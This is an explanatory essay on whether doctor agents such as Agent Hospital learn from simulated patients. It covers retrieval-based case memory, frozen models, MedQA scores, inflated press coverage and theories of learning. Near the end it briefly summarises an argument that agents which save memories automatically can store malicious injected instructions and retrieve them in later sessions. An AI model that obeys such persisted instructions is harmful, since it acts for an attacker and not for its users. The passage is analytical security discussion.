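# Case Memory and Learning in Self-Evolving Doctor Agents

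## Doctor agents that practise on simulated patients

A doctor agent is a program that uses a large language model to question patients, order tests, diagnose and recommend treatment. Several research groups let such programs practise on simulated patients. A language model invents these patients, usually from a description of a disease, so the designers know the correct diagnosis in advance. The best-known example is Agent Hospital, a virtual hospital from Tsinghua University in Beijing. In *Agent Hospital*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) reported that their doctor agent worked through about ten thousand simulated patients in a matter of days. They estimated that a human doctor seeing around a hundred patients a week would take over two years to treat as many. After this practice, they reported, the agent correctly answered 93.06% of a set of medical exam questions, more than any of the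 methods they compared it with.

In Agent Hospital, "treating" a simulated patient meant choosing a test, a diagnosis and a level of treatment from fixed lists, which is less than it means in a clinic. The program checked these choices against the right ones, and nobody had to label cases by hand. The "Zero" in MedAgent-Zero, the name of the training method, refers to this absence of hand labelling and alludes to AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that became superhuman by playing against itself. The two systems learn differently, though. Self-play changed the numbers inside AlphaGo Zero's neural network, whereas ten thousand simulated patients added to a store of text and left Agent Hospital's language model unchanged.

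### The exam and the headlines

The exam questions came from MedQA, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing examination. Jin, Pan and colleagues (2020), in *What Disease does this Patient Have?*, assembled it from professional board exams, with 12,723 questions in English and more in Chinese. Each question offers four answers, and some describe a patient at length while others just ask for a fact. MedQA was originally a test of looking things up. The benchmark collection *Medmarks* (2026) describes the English questions as coming with 18 medical textbooks in which the solver is supposed to find the evidence. The best method of 2020 searched documents, passed the results to a reading program and answered 36.7% of the English questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing.

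Language models have since made looking things up almost unnecessary. GPT-4 scored 86.1% on MedQA in 2023. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports a best score of 94.7% among fourteen newer models, and one with nine billion weights beat GPT-4. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) warns that models may have seen MedQA questions during training, which casts doubt on what the scores measure. A high MedQA score is therefore weak evidence that practice helps, unless it is reported with the same model's score without the practice.

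The well-known 93.06% accuracy is based on 72 of the 1,273 questions in the exam's English test set. Agent Hospital then covered eight respiratory diseases, so Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5 select the related questions. The agent answered 67 of them correctly. The university's announcement, Tsinghua AIR's *AIR Creates a Virtual Hospital, Enabling AI Doctors to Self-Evolve* (2024), limited the result to respiratory disease, as did early reports such as Global Times' *China's first AI hospital town debuts* (2024) and The Decoder's *"Agent Hospital" lets medical AI learn by treating thousands of sim patients*.

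Later coverage tended to drop this qualification. In Ukraine, ITC.ua's *Китай запустив першу у світі ШІ‑лікарню, яка працює повністю автономно* gave 93.06% as the score on MedQA without qualification, but noted that the hospital was still a simulation. The South African Independent on Saturday's *Forget the stethoscope* (2025) applied "over 93%" to a pool of 500,000 synthetic patient cases. MedTech World combined two numbers and wrote that the AI doctors can treat 10,000 patients with 93% accuracy. The 2024 experiments contain no such result. On simulated patients, the agent's best scores were 95.6% for diagnosis and 77.6% for treatment. In January 2026, the Hungarian site Origo ran the headline *Majdnem teljesen elvette az emberi orvosok munkáját a mesterséges intelligencia* ("Artificial intelligence has almost completely taken over the work of human doctors").

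The idea that the agents get better by seeing patients persisted throughout. Beijing Daily's *This Hospital in Beijing to Introduce AI Doctors Next Year* described AI doctors as "continuously evolving". Wei (2025) reported in China Daily's *AI medical system starts real-world testing* that the developers also eliminate agents that perform poorly and let the successful ones continue.

The claims made for the system have grown as it has been commercialised. Tairex, a company that came out of the same Tsinghua institute, launched a new version in October 2026. *医生决策、AI当“分身团队”，能否破局医疗资源不均* (马, 2026), published by the business outlet Yicai, reported 54 AI doctors, millions of simulated patients, more than ten thousand practice consultations a day and a score of over 96% on MedQA. By contrast, an unnamed expert quoted in the article said that ordinary medical AI products do not get stronger from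 having seen more patients. *多智能体协同生态系统将构建医生分身智能体* (马, 2026) reported that outpatient clinics in 18 departments at Beijing Tsinghua Changgung Hospital were testing the system by July 2026.

### What can change inside a doctor agent

A language model computes which words are likely to come next in a text, and it produces an answer by repeating that step. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that govern this computation. Training sets the weights, and a model is frozen when they no longer change. The prompt is the text the model receives for one particular answer, including the instructions, the question and anything else the surrounding program adds. A past case can affect a frozen model's diagnosis only if the prompt contains text about that case or drawn from it.

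Prompts have limited room, so a program that has stored ten thousand cases must choose among them. It usually does so with text embeddings. An embedding model turns a passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. For two vectors *a* and *b* the program computes the cosine similarity,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

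which equals 1 when the directions coincide and lies near 0 when they have little in common. The program embeds the new patient's description, compares it with every stored passage and fetches the closest few. The score measures resemblance and nothing more. Two patients with the same cough can come out as near neighbours and have different diseases.

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) means searching a text store for relevant passages and putting them in the prompt. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which distinguishes parametric memory (what the model learned in training and stores in its weights) from non-parametric memory, a text store that people can inspect, revise or replace. The original system fine-tuned its model (trained it further) to work with the store. Most doctor agents skip that step and give the passages to an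 already trained model.

With these pieces the agent's answer *y* is

y = f(x, R(M, x); θ).

Here *x* is the patient's symptoms, history and test results as the agent sees them. *M* is the case memory, which holds everything the agent has stored from earlier patients. *R* is the retriever, which selects a few items from *M* that resemble *x*. *θ* is the model's weights, and *f* is the model's computation together with its standing instructions. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) use a nearly identical formula in their survey of memory in AI agents, *Anatomy of Agentic Memory*, and stress that memory affects behaviour through the retrieval term, not through updates to *θ*.

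If the standing instructions stay fixed, three things can change with practice. *M* can grow as the agent files more cases and lessons. *R* can change if someone retrains the embedding model or alters the rule for selecting passages. *θ* can change if training continues. The first two are easy to confuse from outside, because a larger *M* contains closer matches, which improves the retrieved text R(M, x) even when *R* itself hasn't changed. Material can also be moved from the text store into trained weights. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) does this with a separate memory module, which learns to shift a model's predictions towards those the model makes with the retrieved text in view, so that the system can then answer without the search.

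Only *M* changed in Agent Hospital. In *Agent Hospital*, an expanded version of the work, Li, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe their models as "frozen during training and inference" and list the frozen base model among the limitations they hope to overcome. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025), an outside account, also describes the process as evolution without parameter updates.

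### One patient, two prompts

An invented patient makes the formula concrete. With nothing yet in *M*, the model might receive this:

> You are a doctor in the respiratory department. Your patient is a 58-year-old woman who has had a dry cough for three weeks. The cough is worse at night. She has no fever or wheeze, and her chest X-ray is normal. She began taking ramipril for high blood pressure six weeks ago. Give the most likely diagnosis.

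Several thousand simulated patients later, the same woman arrives and the prompt is longer:

> You are a doctor in the respiratory department.
>
> Similar past case: man, 63, dry cough for a month, normal chest X-ray, started lisinopril two months earlier. Correct diagnosis: cough caused by an ACE inhibitor.
>
> Similar past case: woman, 55, dry cough for three weeks after a cold, normal chest X-ray. Correct diagnosis: post-infectious cough.
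>
> Lesson from an earlier mistake: if a patient with a dry cough takes an ACE inhibitor, consider the drug as the cause before diagnosing bronchitis.
>
> Patient: woman, 58. Dry cough for three weeks, worse at night. No fever, no wheeze, normal chest X-ray. Started ramipril for high blood pressure six weeks ago. Give the most likely diagnosis.

Suppose the model answers "bronchitis" to the short prompt and "cough caused by ramipril" to the long one. The agent now does better on this patient, and probably on others like her, but the model hasn't changed. Deleting *M* would remove the improvement, and copying *M* to a second agent with the same model would improve that agent at once, even if it had never treated anybody. A sentence from a pharmacology textbook might help the model about as much as the lesson does, with no practice involved. A model that does well on licensing questions very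 likely has the fact about ACE inhibitors in its weights already, in which case the note works as a reminder.

### From Reflexion to the current systems

Written lessons for frozen models predate doctor agents. In *Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023), an agent attempted a task and received a signal of success or failure. A model then wrote a short note on what went wrong, a step called reflection, and the agent tried the same task again with the note in its prompt. With at most three notes in memory, the agent completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based game over a dozen rounds of attempts. Because the agent retried the task it had failed, a note only had to be a good hint about that task, whereas a doctor does not get a dozen attempts at the same patient.

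*Failures Pave the Way* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2023) introduced tuning-free rule accumulation, which uses rules drawn from a model's past mistakes to help it answer new questions. A frozen model answered questions one at a time. When it got one wrong, it wrote rules of the form "if …, then …", and the program kept a rule only if adding it to the prompt corrected the mistake. For each later question, the program fetched the three most relevant rules. On seven sets of questions about social bias, the method raised GPT-3.5's average score from 75.4% to 91.6%.

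In a comparison by Yang and colleagues that bears directly on doctor agents, the model scored 88.7% with retrieved earlier questions as examples and no rules, and 92.3% with both examples and rules. Either kind of note alone gave most of the gain, so their benefits largely overlapped. More notes did not always help, since accuracy on the disability questions fell by 4.5 points when they removed the cap of 100 rules.

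Two of those three researchers, Peng Li and Yang Liu, later worked on Agent Hospital, which stores both kinds of note about patients: a case base of correctly handled cases and an experience base of rules the agent wrote after its mistakes. The January 2025 version expanded the hospital from eight diseases to 339. MedAgentSim, another simulated hospital, also used past cases for self-improvement. *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025), the survey that describes MedAgentSim, cautions that success in simulated cases does not establish clinical validity.

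In 2026 researchers began to measure improvement over time in its own right. *MedEvoEval* (2026) evaluates how doctor agents continually evolve over simulated clinical episodes. *MedZERO* (2026) proposes a self-evolving framework for cases where the agent must gather the information it needs before answering, and lists Agent Hospital as a predecessor. Work based on Reflexion's idea has split into branches. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes using written feedback to refine reasoning at answer time from using it to change the model's weights. In medicine, Zhu, Tian and colleagues still call self-evolution "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability" in *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (2026).

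*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) applies the term "self-evolving" to agents that modify their weights, context (which includes memory), tools or architecture based on their own experience. The term can describe an agent that keeps adding to a text file or one that retrains its model every night, so it does not specify what kind of change has taken place.

If only *M* grows in Agent Hospital and similar systems, has the doctor agent learned, or does its prompt just contain better notes? The agent has arguably learned, because its experience improves its behaviour, and the improvement lasts and can extend to patients it has never met. But the model would give the same answers if someone else had written the notes. The disagreement is partly about what "learned" means, but experiments can settle the factual part, which is whether ten thousand simulated patients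 add anything to the prompt that searching a good textbook would not.

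## What Agent Hospital stores and what it sends to the model

The value of simulated patients over a textbook depends partly on what the case memory stores about them. The January 2025 version of the Agent Hospital paper gives enough detail to work this out. Li and colleagues use Kenneth Morgan, a simulated 55-year-old who wakes up with red, painful, blistered skin, as their running example. He has herpes zoster (shingles), which develops when the chickenpox virus becomes active again years after the first infection.

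Agent Hospital shows Morgan, a patient, walking through a small animated hospital. A nurse agent sends him to dermatology, where he sees Robert Thompson, one of 42 doctor agents. If the treatment fails, Morgan comes back and complains. What Thompson's program stores depends on the text describing Morgan, the text the program adds to it, and whether the answer turns out right, not on the animation.

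### How the program invents a patient

Morgan's disease was chosen first, and his other details were based on it. Li and colleagues took the disease descriptions from Baidu Health Encyclopedia, a Chinese reference site, and kept only the symptoms, typical test findings and treatments. The entry for COVID-19, for example, lists symptoms, typical blood and X-ray findings, and one treatment plan each for mild, moderate and severe illness. They chose the diseases from a list of common ones on DXY, a Chinese medical website, and had GPT-4 suggest more for departments that had too few. This gave 339 diseases in 21 clinical departments.

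A language model was given the disease "herpes zoster" (shingles) and made up a patient named Morgan, a 55-year-old man. His age fits the knowledge base, which notes that people over 50 are more likely to get shingles. The model gave him a history of chickenpox for a similar reason, then added blisters, pain and a rash. To generate his test results, the model received a prompt to act as a dermatology expert and write realistic results that did not name the disease. The prompt included the disease, its severity, the symptoms and reference standards for the tests. Morgan's results include antibodies to the varicella-zoster virus in his blood and a positive PCR test for the virus in his blister fluid. A "quality control agent" then checks each patient against the knowledge base.

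Morgan's case is therefore close to a paraphrase of an encyclopedia entry. This process would rarely produce a patient whose shingles differed from the entry's description, and the quality check would tend to remove such a patient.

The process can also count a reasonable diagnosis as a mistake. The 2024 version of the paper prints the full record of an earlier Kenneth Morgan, aged 42, whose official diagnosis is severe acute nasopharyngitis (a bad cold). His record lists complete loss of smell and taste, ground-glass opacities in both lungs and antibodies to the virus that causes COVID-19. Many doctors would suspect COVID-19, but the simulation would mark that answer wrong and the agent would write itself a lesson about it.

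Three members of the team later returned to the problem of inventing patients. In *Patient-Zero*, Lai, Ma and Liu (2025) used the same encyclopedia but stopped feeding its entries directly to the model, because the formats varied and much of the content was irrelevant. People now check each entry and turn it into an outline, from which the model writes the patient's basic information and then the test results. Five language models judged the accuracy of the finished records against the disease knowledge base, and their averages ranged from 95% to almost 100%. These scores therefore mainly measure faithfulness to the encyclopedia, not how closely the records resemble patients in a real hospital.

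### From the patient to the prompt

Thompson's program hides the term "herpes zoster" from the model and shows it everything else about Morgan. Before asking for a diagnosis, it searches the two parts of the case memory, the case base and the experience base. Each case or rule is stored with the question that gave rise to it. The program embeds the questions with OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002 and retrieves the cases and rules whose questions have the highest cosine similarity to the current one. This score gives no special weight to a positive PCR test, although to a doctor it would matter far more than, say, the patient's age. For the rules only, a language model then judges whether each one would help with the current patient.

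For Morgan, Li and colleagues show three retrieved cases and three rules. The prompt has four parts: an instruction that sets the agent's role, the patient's information, a list of candidate answers, and the retrieved material. Assembled, it would look roughly like this (the wording is shortened and the list of diseases is illustrative):

> You are a dermatologist.
>
> Patient: man, 55, has had chickenpox. Blisters, pain, vesicular rash, red skin. Blood test: antibodies to varicella-zoster virus. Blister fluid: PCR positive for the same virus.
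>
> Possible diagnoses: chickenpox, eczema, herpes zoster, psoriasis … If none of these fits, suggest another.
>
> Similar cases: man, 52, has had chickenpox, with blisters, pain and rash: herpes zoster. Man, 51, history of depression, with pain and vesicular rash: herpes zoster. Woman, 37, with blisters and pain: chickenpox.
>
> Lessons: Herpes zoster was misdiagnosed as chickenpox, so look for distinguishing features such as infection with varicella-zoster virus. The risk of herpes zoster rises with age. People who have had chickenpox are more likely to get herpes zoster if their immune system is weak.

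The model outputs "herpes zoster" and an explanation that cites the symptoms, the test results, the diagnoses in the similar cases, and the lessons about age and medical history.

The candidate list makes the task easier than an open question. There are 339 diseases in 21 departments, so an average list would have about sixteen entries. The retrieved cases narrow the choice further, since two of the three already carry the right diagnosis. This is to be expected, because a department's 20,000 training patients derive from a small number of encyclopedia entries, with more than a thousand patients per disease on average, and many of them share Morgan's entry. A program that copied the most common diagnosis among the three cases would also have answered "herpes zoster". The example does not show how the model would have answered with an empty memory.

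Two of the three lessons are facts that were used to create Morgan. He is 55 because of the encyclopedia's point about age, and a lesson about age then helps the agent diagnose him. The information passes from the knowledge base to the patients and back into the prompt as experience.

The remaining lesson is medically odd because varicella-zoster virus causes both chickenpox and shingles (herpes zoster), so detecting it doesn't show which of the two a patient has. A more useful clue would be a rash confined to a strip on one side of the body, but Morgan's record doesn't mention where his rash is. The lesson still pushes the model towards the right answer, because it contains the words "herpes zoster" and describes chickenpox as a mistake.

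On MedQA, accuracy was highest, at 92.22%, with three cases and four rules in the prompt. Using two rules instead of four gave 91.04%, and using eight gave 91.52%. Adding a fourth or fifth case also lowered accuracy slightly, and Li and colleagues suspect that the extra cases were irrelevant and distracted the model. The best and worst settings differ by about fifteen questions out of 1,273. Li and colleagues compared the settings on the same questions they used for their main result, so that result benefits from a setting chosen on the test questions.

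These small numbers also limit what practice can do. After 20,000 patients the model still sees about seven stored items per question.

### What the program writes back

After each decision, the program compares the agent's answer with the disease used to generate the patient. If the answer is right, the program stores the question and answer as a pair in the case base. Choosing tests and making a diagnosis are separate tasks with separate stores. The question contains the symptoms when the task is choosing tests, and both the symptoms and the test results when the task is making a diagnosis. In the 2024 version, the answer also included the model's chain of reasoning.

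If the answer is wrong, a reflection step gives the model both its own answer and the correct one, and the model writes a rule intended to prevent the mistake in future. The program tests the rule before keeping it, but the paper gives two different accounts of this test.

According to the main text, the agent tries the same patient again with the new rule, and the rule is kept if the agent now succeeds. The 2024 version describes the same test, which matches the one Yang and colleagues used for their rules about social bias. According to the appendix, the program tests the rule on other questions, drawn from exemplary cases in medical documents, and discards it if it leads to a wrong diagnosis. Perhaps the program runs both tests in turn, but neither passage mentions the other's test.

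A rule can pass the first test without teaching the agent anything general, because it can give the answer away. A rule that says "It was herpes zoster, not chickenpox" will correct the diagnosis for the patient it came from even if the rest of the rule makes no medical sense. The odd lesson about the virus would probably pass this way. The test on other questions is harder to pass by accident, but a correct answer is still weak evidence that the rule helped unless the model gets the same question wrong without it. The appendix describes no such comparison.

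Because differences in format distorted the search, the model rewrites the surviving rules to match examples that people selected by hand, and the program tests them again. Li and colleagues describe no step for removing rules that later turn out to be bad. Yang and colleagues' model, by contrast, compared each new rule with similar old ones and kept only the newer when two duplicated or contradicted each other. In Agent Hospital, the cardiology agent's accuracy dropped temporarily between 12,000 and 14,000 patients, and Li and colleagues suggest unhelpful rules as a possible reason.

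In a worked example from the 2024 version, a patient has had a dry cough, a dry mouth and throat discomfort for two weeks. With an empty memory, the agent got the test, the diagnosis and the treatment wrong. Adding only rules corrected the test and the diagnosis, adding only cases corrected the diagnosis and the treatment, and adding both corrected all three. This is a fairly clear example of the two stores complementing each other, but a single patient is limited evidence.

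The correct diagnosis, however, was chronic bronchitis. Doctors normally reserve that term for a cough that brings up phlegm for at least three months a year in two consecutive years. According to the retrieved rule, a blood test pointing to a bacterial infection fits chronic bronchitis better than a cold, and all three retrieved cases had the same diagnosis. Li and colleagues present this case as a success for the memory. The memory did help the agent give the answer the simulator counted as correct, but the same advice would mislead it in a clinic. The training loop can't catch such an error because the simulator supplies both the patients and the verdicts on the agent's diagnoses.

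### Reading books

Doctor agents also "read" medical documents outside working hours. In practice, a language model rewrites the documents as multiple-choice questions in the same format as the questions about patients, and the new questions go into the case base. The stated purpose is "to avoid parametric knowledge learning", that is, to add knowledge without changing the model's weights.

In 2024, Li and colleagues reported using about four million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the Merck Manuals, a standard medical reference, and over five million from a medical news site. At that stage the agent had one library of cases from patients and another from documents. For the exam on which it scored 93.06%, its cases came from the document library, and only its rules came from simulated patients. The researchers used the document cases because, they wrote, documents "align the reality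 well". The agent retrieved two cases and two rules per question, so about half of the retrieved text behind the best-known result in this field was reference material in quiz form.

The 2025 version describes a single case base in which a "medical case" can be either a simulated patient whom the agent diagnosed correctly or a question that a language model made from a book.

The second kind seems to be the important one for the exam. Li and colleagues show what the agent retrieved for a MedQA question about a 29-year-old woman who has lost weight, always feels warm and has a tremor. The question asks for the best single treatment, and the answer is methimazole, a drug against an overactive thyroid. The first retrieved case is a multiple-choice question that describes a woman with similar complaints and asks for the most common cause of an overactive thyroid. The second asks how to start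 medication for a 72-year-old woman with an *under*active thyroid. The answers explain Graves' disease and the right starting dose for elderly patients. Both cases read like exam preparation material. Li and colleagues say that the second reminded the agent to consider the patient's age, and that this helped it reject radioiodine therapy.

Li and colleagues also tested a hybrid version that added MedQA's own training questions to the case base. This required no redesign because the retriever handles all question-answer pairs the same way, whatever their source. For the same reason, a rise in exam scores cannot by itself show that treating patients helped. Eleven of the hospital's 32 departments, including biochemistry and pathology, have no patients, and their agents improve only by reading.

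### How much human input remains

Agent Hospital does without hand-labelled cases only in a narrow sense. People wrote the encyclopedia that determines which answers are correct, as well as the Merck Manuals and the list of common diseases, and they chose the formatting examples for the rules. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* also lists manual verification among the steps that went into the patients' records. Unlike a Go program, which can rely on the game's rules to determine the winner, Agent Hospital takes its correct answers from a reference work through a language model that can introduce errors.

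Real hospitals divide their departments in different ways, so Li and colleagues chose Agent Hospital's departments by having GPT-4 sort all the questions in MedQA's test set by department. The agents' specialties therefore match the exam's topics from the start. This doesn't give away any answers, but it makes the exam a less independent test of the hospital than it appears.

### A frozen model with a replaceable memory

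The two stores and the retrieval method do not change the language model. Li and colleagues call their retrieval method RAG, and say they added the two stores because they used proprietary models.

The dermatologist and the cardiologist can therefore be the same model with different instructions, candidate lists and files. Because the files are text, anyone can empty them, copy them to another agent or keep earlier versions to choose from. In the 2024 experiments, Li and colleagues saved the rules after every 2,000 patients, tested each copy on the exam questions and chose the one saved after 8,000 patients, which beat all the rival methods.

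Experience can apparently even transfer to a different model. All the 2024 simulation experiments ran on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 also took the exam with the rules from simulated patients, and it did better with them than without. If those were the same rules, GPT-4 was using notes on GPT-3.5's mistakes with patients GPT-4 had never seen. Human doctors do something similar when they read case reports about patients they haven't treated.

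The model was frozen in the sense that practice did not change its weights, but OpenAI, which owned the model, may have changed them. During a run of 50,000 patients in the respiratory department, the rate at which mistakes and rules accumulated changed slightly at around 30,000 patients. Li and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had updated its service. A curve of performance over time would therefore combine the effects of accumulated memory and any model updates. Rerunning the test with an empty memory at each point would separate them.

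Besides the frozen model, Li and colleagues list two medical limitations. The agents recommend treatment only in broad terms, and doctor agents from different departments do not consult each other. The commercial version now addresses the second limitation. In its October announcement, Tairex (2026) gives the example of an endocrinology agent that suggests a beta-blocker for a patient with palpitations and a history of asthma. A respiratory agent objects that some beta-blockers can narrow the airways, and the human physician sees the disagreement and decides.

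It is less clear whether the model is still frozen. 马 describes a two-layer design, with virtual training followed by "validation and fine-tuning" in the real world. Fine-tuning normally means changing the weights, but companies also use the word loosely for adjusting prompts or stored text, and neither 马 nor Tairex specifies what the system adjusts. 马 adds that the virtual training needs far less computing power than training a medical model usually does, as one would expect if the virtual patients still only fill a text store.

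## Definitions of learning and the arguments over them

Many computer scientists first meet a definition of learning in Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*. Under that definition, a program learns if its score on some set of tasks improves as it gains experience. The program's weights don't have to change, so a frozen model with a growing case memory can learn. For example, if the task is diagnosing simulated patients and the experience is the patients treated so far, the model has learned if it gets a larger share of diagnoses right after 10,000 patients than after 100.

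Mitchell's definition doesn't restrict how a program improves, but anyone who uses it has to name the task, the performance measure and the experience, and people who write about doctor agents often don't. If the task is a licensing exam, getting better at diagnosing simulated patients isn't enough to show learning. Quiz questions made from books also don't count as experience if the experience is supposed to be simulated patients.

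### Changes in behaviour and changes inside

Psychologists have argued for much longer about what "learning" means. Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, point to a list of more than 50 definitions from psychology, neuroscience, behavioural ecology and computer science. They describe the main split as one between functional definitions, which refer to a change in behaviour, and structural definitions, which refer to a change inside the system.

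In *What is learning?*, De Houwer, Barnes-Holmes and Moors defend a functional definition of learning as a change in an organism's behaviour that results from regularities in its environment. They chose the word "regularities" to exclude cases like a person jumping at a loud bang, where experience changes behaviour but nobody would call it learning. Two things that occur together form a regularity, even if they do so only once, so a single patient whose blisters come with the diagnosis "herpes zoster" would count as one.

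This definition doesn't require the new behaviour to be better. An agent that picks up a false rule about chronic bronchitis from its simulator has learned, although under Mitchell's definition it has not if its score falls. Saying that an agent learned from patients also means that the patients caused the change, so an improvement that comes from, for instance, an update to the underlying model doesn't count.

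De Houwer and Sean Hughes later extended the definition from organisms to systems in general. In the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer explains that different systems probably store information in different ways, so a definition based on storage makes them hard to compare. On this view, it makes no difference whether a doctor agent keeps its experience in weights or in a text file.

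The best argument for the structural side is latent learning. In a 1930 experiment, Tolman and Honzik let rats explore a maze with no food in it. The rats' behaviour showed little sign of learning until food appeared, and then they quickly found their way to it. Similarly, if a doctor agent files a case of a rare disease, its answers stay the same until a similar patient arrives, perhaps months later. It seems odd to say that the agent learned about the disease only when that patient arrived.

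Lövdén and colleagues combine the two approaches. They define learning as a process in which information from a system's environment changes the system's properties as the system processes it, which in turn changes the range of things the system can do and how it reacts to that information. They warn that a definition restricted to one kind of internal change, such as changes to connection weights in a neural network, may be too narrow to use across disciplines.

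Whether a frozen model meets this definition depends on what counts as the system. The language model has not changed, but the doctor agent, which is the model plus the surrounding program and its files, has. It seems more natural to measure the whole agent, since that is what a patient would deal with. However, uploading a textbook to the agent also gives it information that changes its later answers, so that would count as learning too. This is reasonable, since we say that students learn from books, but it means the definition does not distinguish between ten thousand simulated patients and one upload of the Merck Manuals.

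### Programs that learn by filing cases

Computer science has a long tradition of counting storage as learning. *Instance-Based Learning Algorithms* (David Aha, Dennis Kibler and Marc Albert, 1991) describes a family of programs that learn by storing examples. The simplest, IB1, keeps every training example and gives a new item the label of the most similar stored example. It never forms a general rule. IB2 saves space by keeping only the examples it got wrong. IB3 also tracks how well each stored example predicts later ones, and drops the poor predictors.

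Agent Hospital stores the cases it got right, which is nearly the opposite of what IB2 does. Removing stored items that perform poorly, as IB3 does, might have helped with the bad rules that Li and colleagues suspected in cardiology.

Case-based reasoning is a broader version of the same idea. Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza set out its standard cycle in 1994: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise the solution if it fails, and retain the result for next time. They treated learning as a natural by-product of solving problems. A doctor agent follows much the same cycle, and the simulator supplies the right answer.

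Anyone who says that a program with fixed weights can't learn therefore has to explain why three decades of work on stored examples wasn't about learning. IB1 can't classify anything with an empty memory, so all its accuracy comes from its examples. But a doctor agent with an empty memory still has a language model that may pass a licensing exam, so only the difference from that starting point can count as learning from patients.

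### How physicians use past patients

Human doctors also diagnose by resemblance. *Role of specific similarity in a medical diagnostic task* (Brooks, Norman and Allen, 1991) reports three experiments in which medical residents and general practitioners diagnosed skin disorders after seeing other cases in the same setting. An earlier case helped more if it resembled the new one than if it merely had the same diagnosis. So the earlier case did more than bring the disease to mind, since any case of that disease would have done that.

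The questions were multiple-choice and always included the right diagnosis, so the doctors who had seen dissimilar cases weren't at a disadvantage if they couldn't think of the disease's name. The effect also occurred when the test came two weeks after the earlier case. It did not depend on whether the doctors gave a quick first impression or argued for several alternatives before choosing.

*The Non-Analytical Basis of Clinical Reasoning* attributes about 30% of diagnosis in dermatology studies to such specific similarity. Dermatology is probably a favourable field for it because much of the evidence is visible at a glance.

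Resemblance also misleads experts. Norman, Rosenthal and colleagues (1989) found that expert dermatologists still made a significant share of their errors on slides that were relatively easy for residents. This is hard to explain if expertise consists of mastering complex rules. The researchers suggested that experts recognise patterns rapidly and sometimes confuse a patient with a similar earlier one. A program that retrieves cases by cosine similarity can make the same kind of mistake.

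In a small study, Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman found that 12 medical students who had not begun clinical training did better with a similarity-based strategy, especially on atypical cases, while residents benefited from an analytic strategy. How much a doctor should rely on past cases may therefore depend on what else the doctor knows.

The theory of illness scripts is meant to account for both kinds of knowledge. Paul Feltovich and Howard Barrows proposed in the 1980s that doctors organise what they know about a disease around the conditions that make it likely, the fault in the body, and the consequences. A script for shingles would link age and past chickenpox to a virus reactivating in a nerve, and link that reactivation to pain and a rash in a strip on one side of the body. *LCS*, a chapter based on Feltovich's dissertation, explains that his earlier research at the University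 of Minnesota had already treated expertise as depending on how knowledge is organised. In a later version of the theory, Henk Schmidt, Geoffrey Norman and Henny Boshuizen argued that students start with detailed causal knowledge, compress it into scripts through practice, and also keep memories of individual patients.

According to this theory, a good doctor both remembers past cases and has reorganised knowledge. The research therefore supports giving an agent past cases, but it doesn't show that storing cases is enough to become an expert. A doctor's brain also changes when the doctor remembers a patient, whereas a frozen model stays the same when the agent stores a case.

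### The case that stored text is only a memo

*Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory* (Xu, Dai and Zhang, 2026) makes the fullest argument against calling this learning. It divides everything that can alter an agent's output into changes to its lasting adaptive state (weights, or small trained additions to them) and changes to the text in its prompt. Retrieved cases, written reflections and skill files all belong to the second group. Xu and colleagues compare these to a diary, because a lesson someone has written down helps only if a new situation prompts the right search, whereas a lesson they have absorbed is available everywhere.

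Their mathematical argument concerns combinations. Suppose a field has *k* basic concepts, and the agent must know what happens when any two of them meet. There are N = k(k − 1)/2 such pairs. The agent has stored the answers for *n* of them. Xu and colleagues make one central assumption: for a pair not in the store, the frozen model gets the answer right with probability at most ᾱ, which is below 1, even after reading the most relevant stored examples. If it always gets the stored pairs right, its accuracy over all pairs is at most

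n/N + (1 − n/N) ᾱ.

For an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, where δ is the error rate one is willing to accept, the store must then contain at least

n ≥ N (1 − δ − ᾱ) / (1 − ᾱ)

pairs, provided that ᾱ is below the target.

An agent that must predict the effect of taking any two of 100 drugs together has 4,950 pairs to cover. If the frozen model gets 60% of unseen pairs right and the target is 90%, the memory must hold three quarters of all the pairs, or 3,713. With 200 drugs it must hold 14,925, so doubling the number of drugs roughly quadruples the number of cases needed.

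A trained model could escape this growth by finding the rule behind the pairs. By a standard result in learning theory, a suitable learner needs on the order of

(d log(1/δ) + log(1/β)) / δ

examples to reach the same target with probability at least 1 − β. Here *d* measures how rich the set of candidate rules is, and the set must contain the true rule. If *d* grows more slowly than the number of pairs, training eventually needs far fewer examples than storage does.

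Xu and colleagues pair the theorem with what they call the frozen novice problem, which is that an agent starts each session from the same weights, however many notes it has written. They cite a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, in which physics novices grouped problems by surface features such as inclined planes, while experts grouped them by principles such as conservation of energy. They argue that expertise comes from reorganising knowledge, which the brain does by changing its connections, and that an agent that only adds records never goes through this change.

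They also argue that saving memories automatically creates a security risk. A malicious instruction that enters an agent's prompt normally disappears when the session ends, but an agent that automatically saves what it reads may retrieve the instruction in later sessions. If each contact with outside material has probability *p* of storing such an instruction, the chance of storing at least one in *N* independent contacts is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which approaches 1 as *N* grows. This risk has little to do with whether the agent learns, but a bad medical rule can persist in the same way without an attacker.

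### Where the memo argument holds

Xu and colleagues concede that retrieval was the right choice for deployed products, because people can inspect, correct and delete stored text. They accept that a memory-assisted agent may improve substantially, and that a frozen model can work out a rule from examples in its prompt or apply one stated there. If the model reaches the target accuracy that way, the theorem does not apply. They also acknowledge that they have not compared training and retrieval on a leading model with equal computing budgets.

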